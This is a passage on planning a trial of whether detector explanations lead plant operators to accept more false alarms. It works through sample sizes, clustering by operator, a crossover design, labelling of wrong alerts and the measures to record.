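A site can find out for itself by giving some operators the explanations and others the same alerts without them. The main outcome should be the share of wrong alerts that operators accept. Suppose they now accept 30% and the site would want to know if explanations raised this to 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong alerts needed in each group is

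n = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160.

This would be enough if every decision were independent, but some operators are more lenient than others, so ten decisions by one person tell less than ten decisions by ten people. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in decisions comes from differences between operators. If it is 0.1 and each operator judges ten wrong alerts, the sample has to grow by a factor of

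1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9,

to about 304 wrong alerts per group. That means 31 operators in each group, or 62 in all.

Few plants have that many operators, and collecting more alerts from each operator helps only up to a point. With 20 operators per group, each would have to judge 36 wrong alerts. With 16 or fewer, no number of alerts would be enough, because adding alerts would not average out the differences between operators.

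A smaller site can have each operator work some weeks with explanations and some without, with half the operators starting in each condition. Comparing operators with themselves removes most of the differences in leniency. If those differences stay constant, about 144 wrong alerts per condition would be enough, or 12 for each of 12 operators. However, operators may carry habits from one period to the next, because they will still remember which sensors the explanations taught them to look at.

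The site also needs to know which alerts were wrong. It can investigate every alert in the trial, or mix in old alerts whose cause the maintenance crew has already established, shown with the detector's original explanations. Someone has to intercept callouts for the old alerts so that no real crew is sent out. If operators would recognise recent cases, the site will have to use older ones.

The trial should record how many real alerts operators accept as well as how many wrong ones, because they could lower the second number by dismissing everything. It should also record whether they open the raw data before deciding, and how long they take. In the plant with 19 real alerts for every 100 wrong ones, each group would see only about 58 real alerts alongside 304 wrong ones. That is too few to estimate precisely how often operators accept real alerts, so it may be worth adding old real alerts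 as well. A workload questionnaire at the end of each shift would show whether any time saved made the work feel easier.

Twelve wrong alerts could pass through a busy queue in a morning, but a trial that short would mostly measure operators' curiosity about a new screen. It would be better to spread the alerts over six or eight weeks and compare the first two weeks with the last two. Before starting, the site should also write down how large a rise in accepted wrong alerts would lead it to switch the explanations off, since that decision becomes harder once people are used to them.
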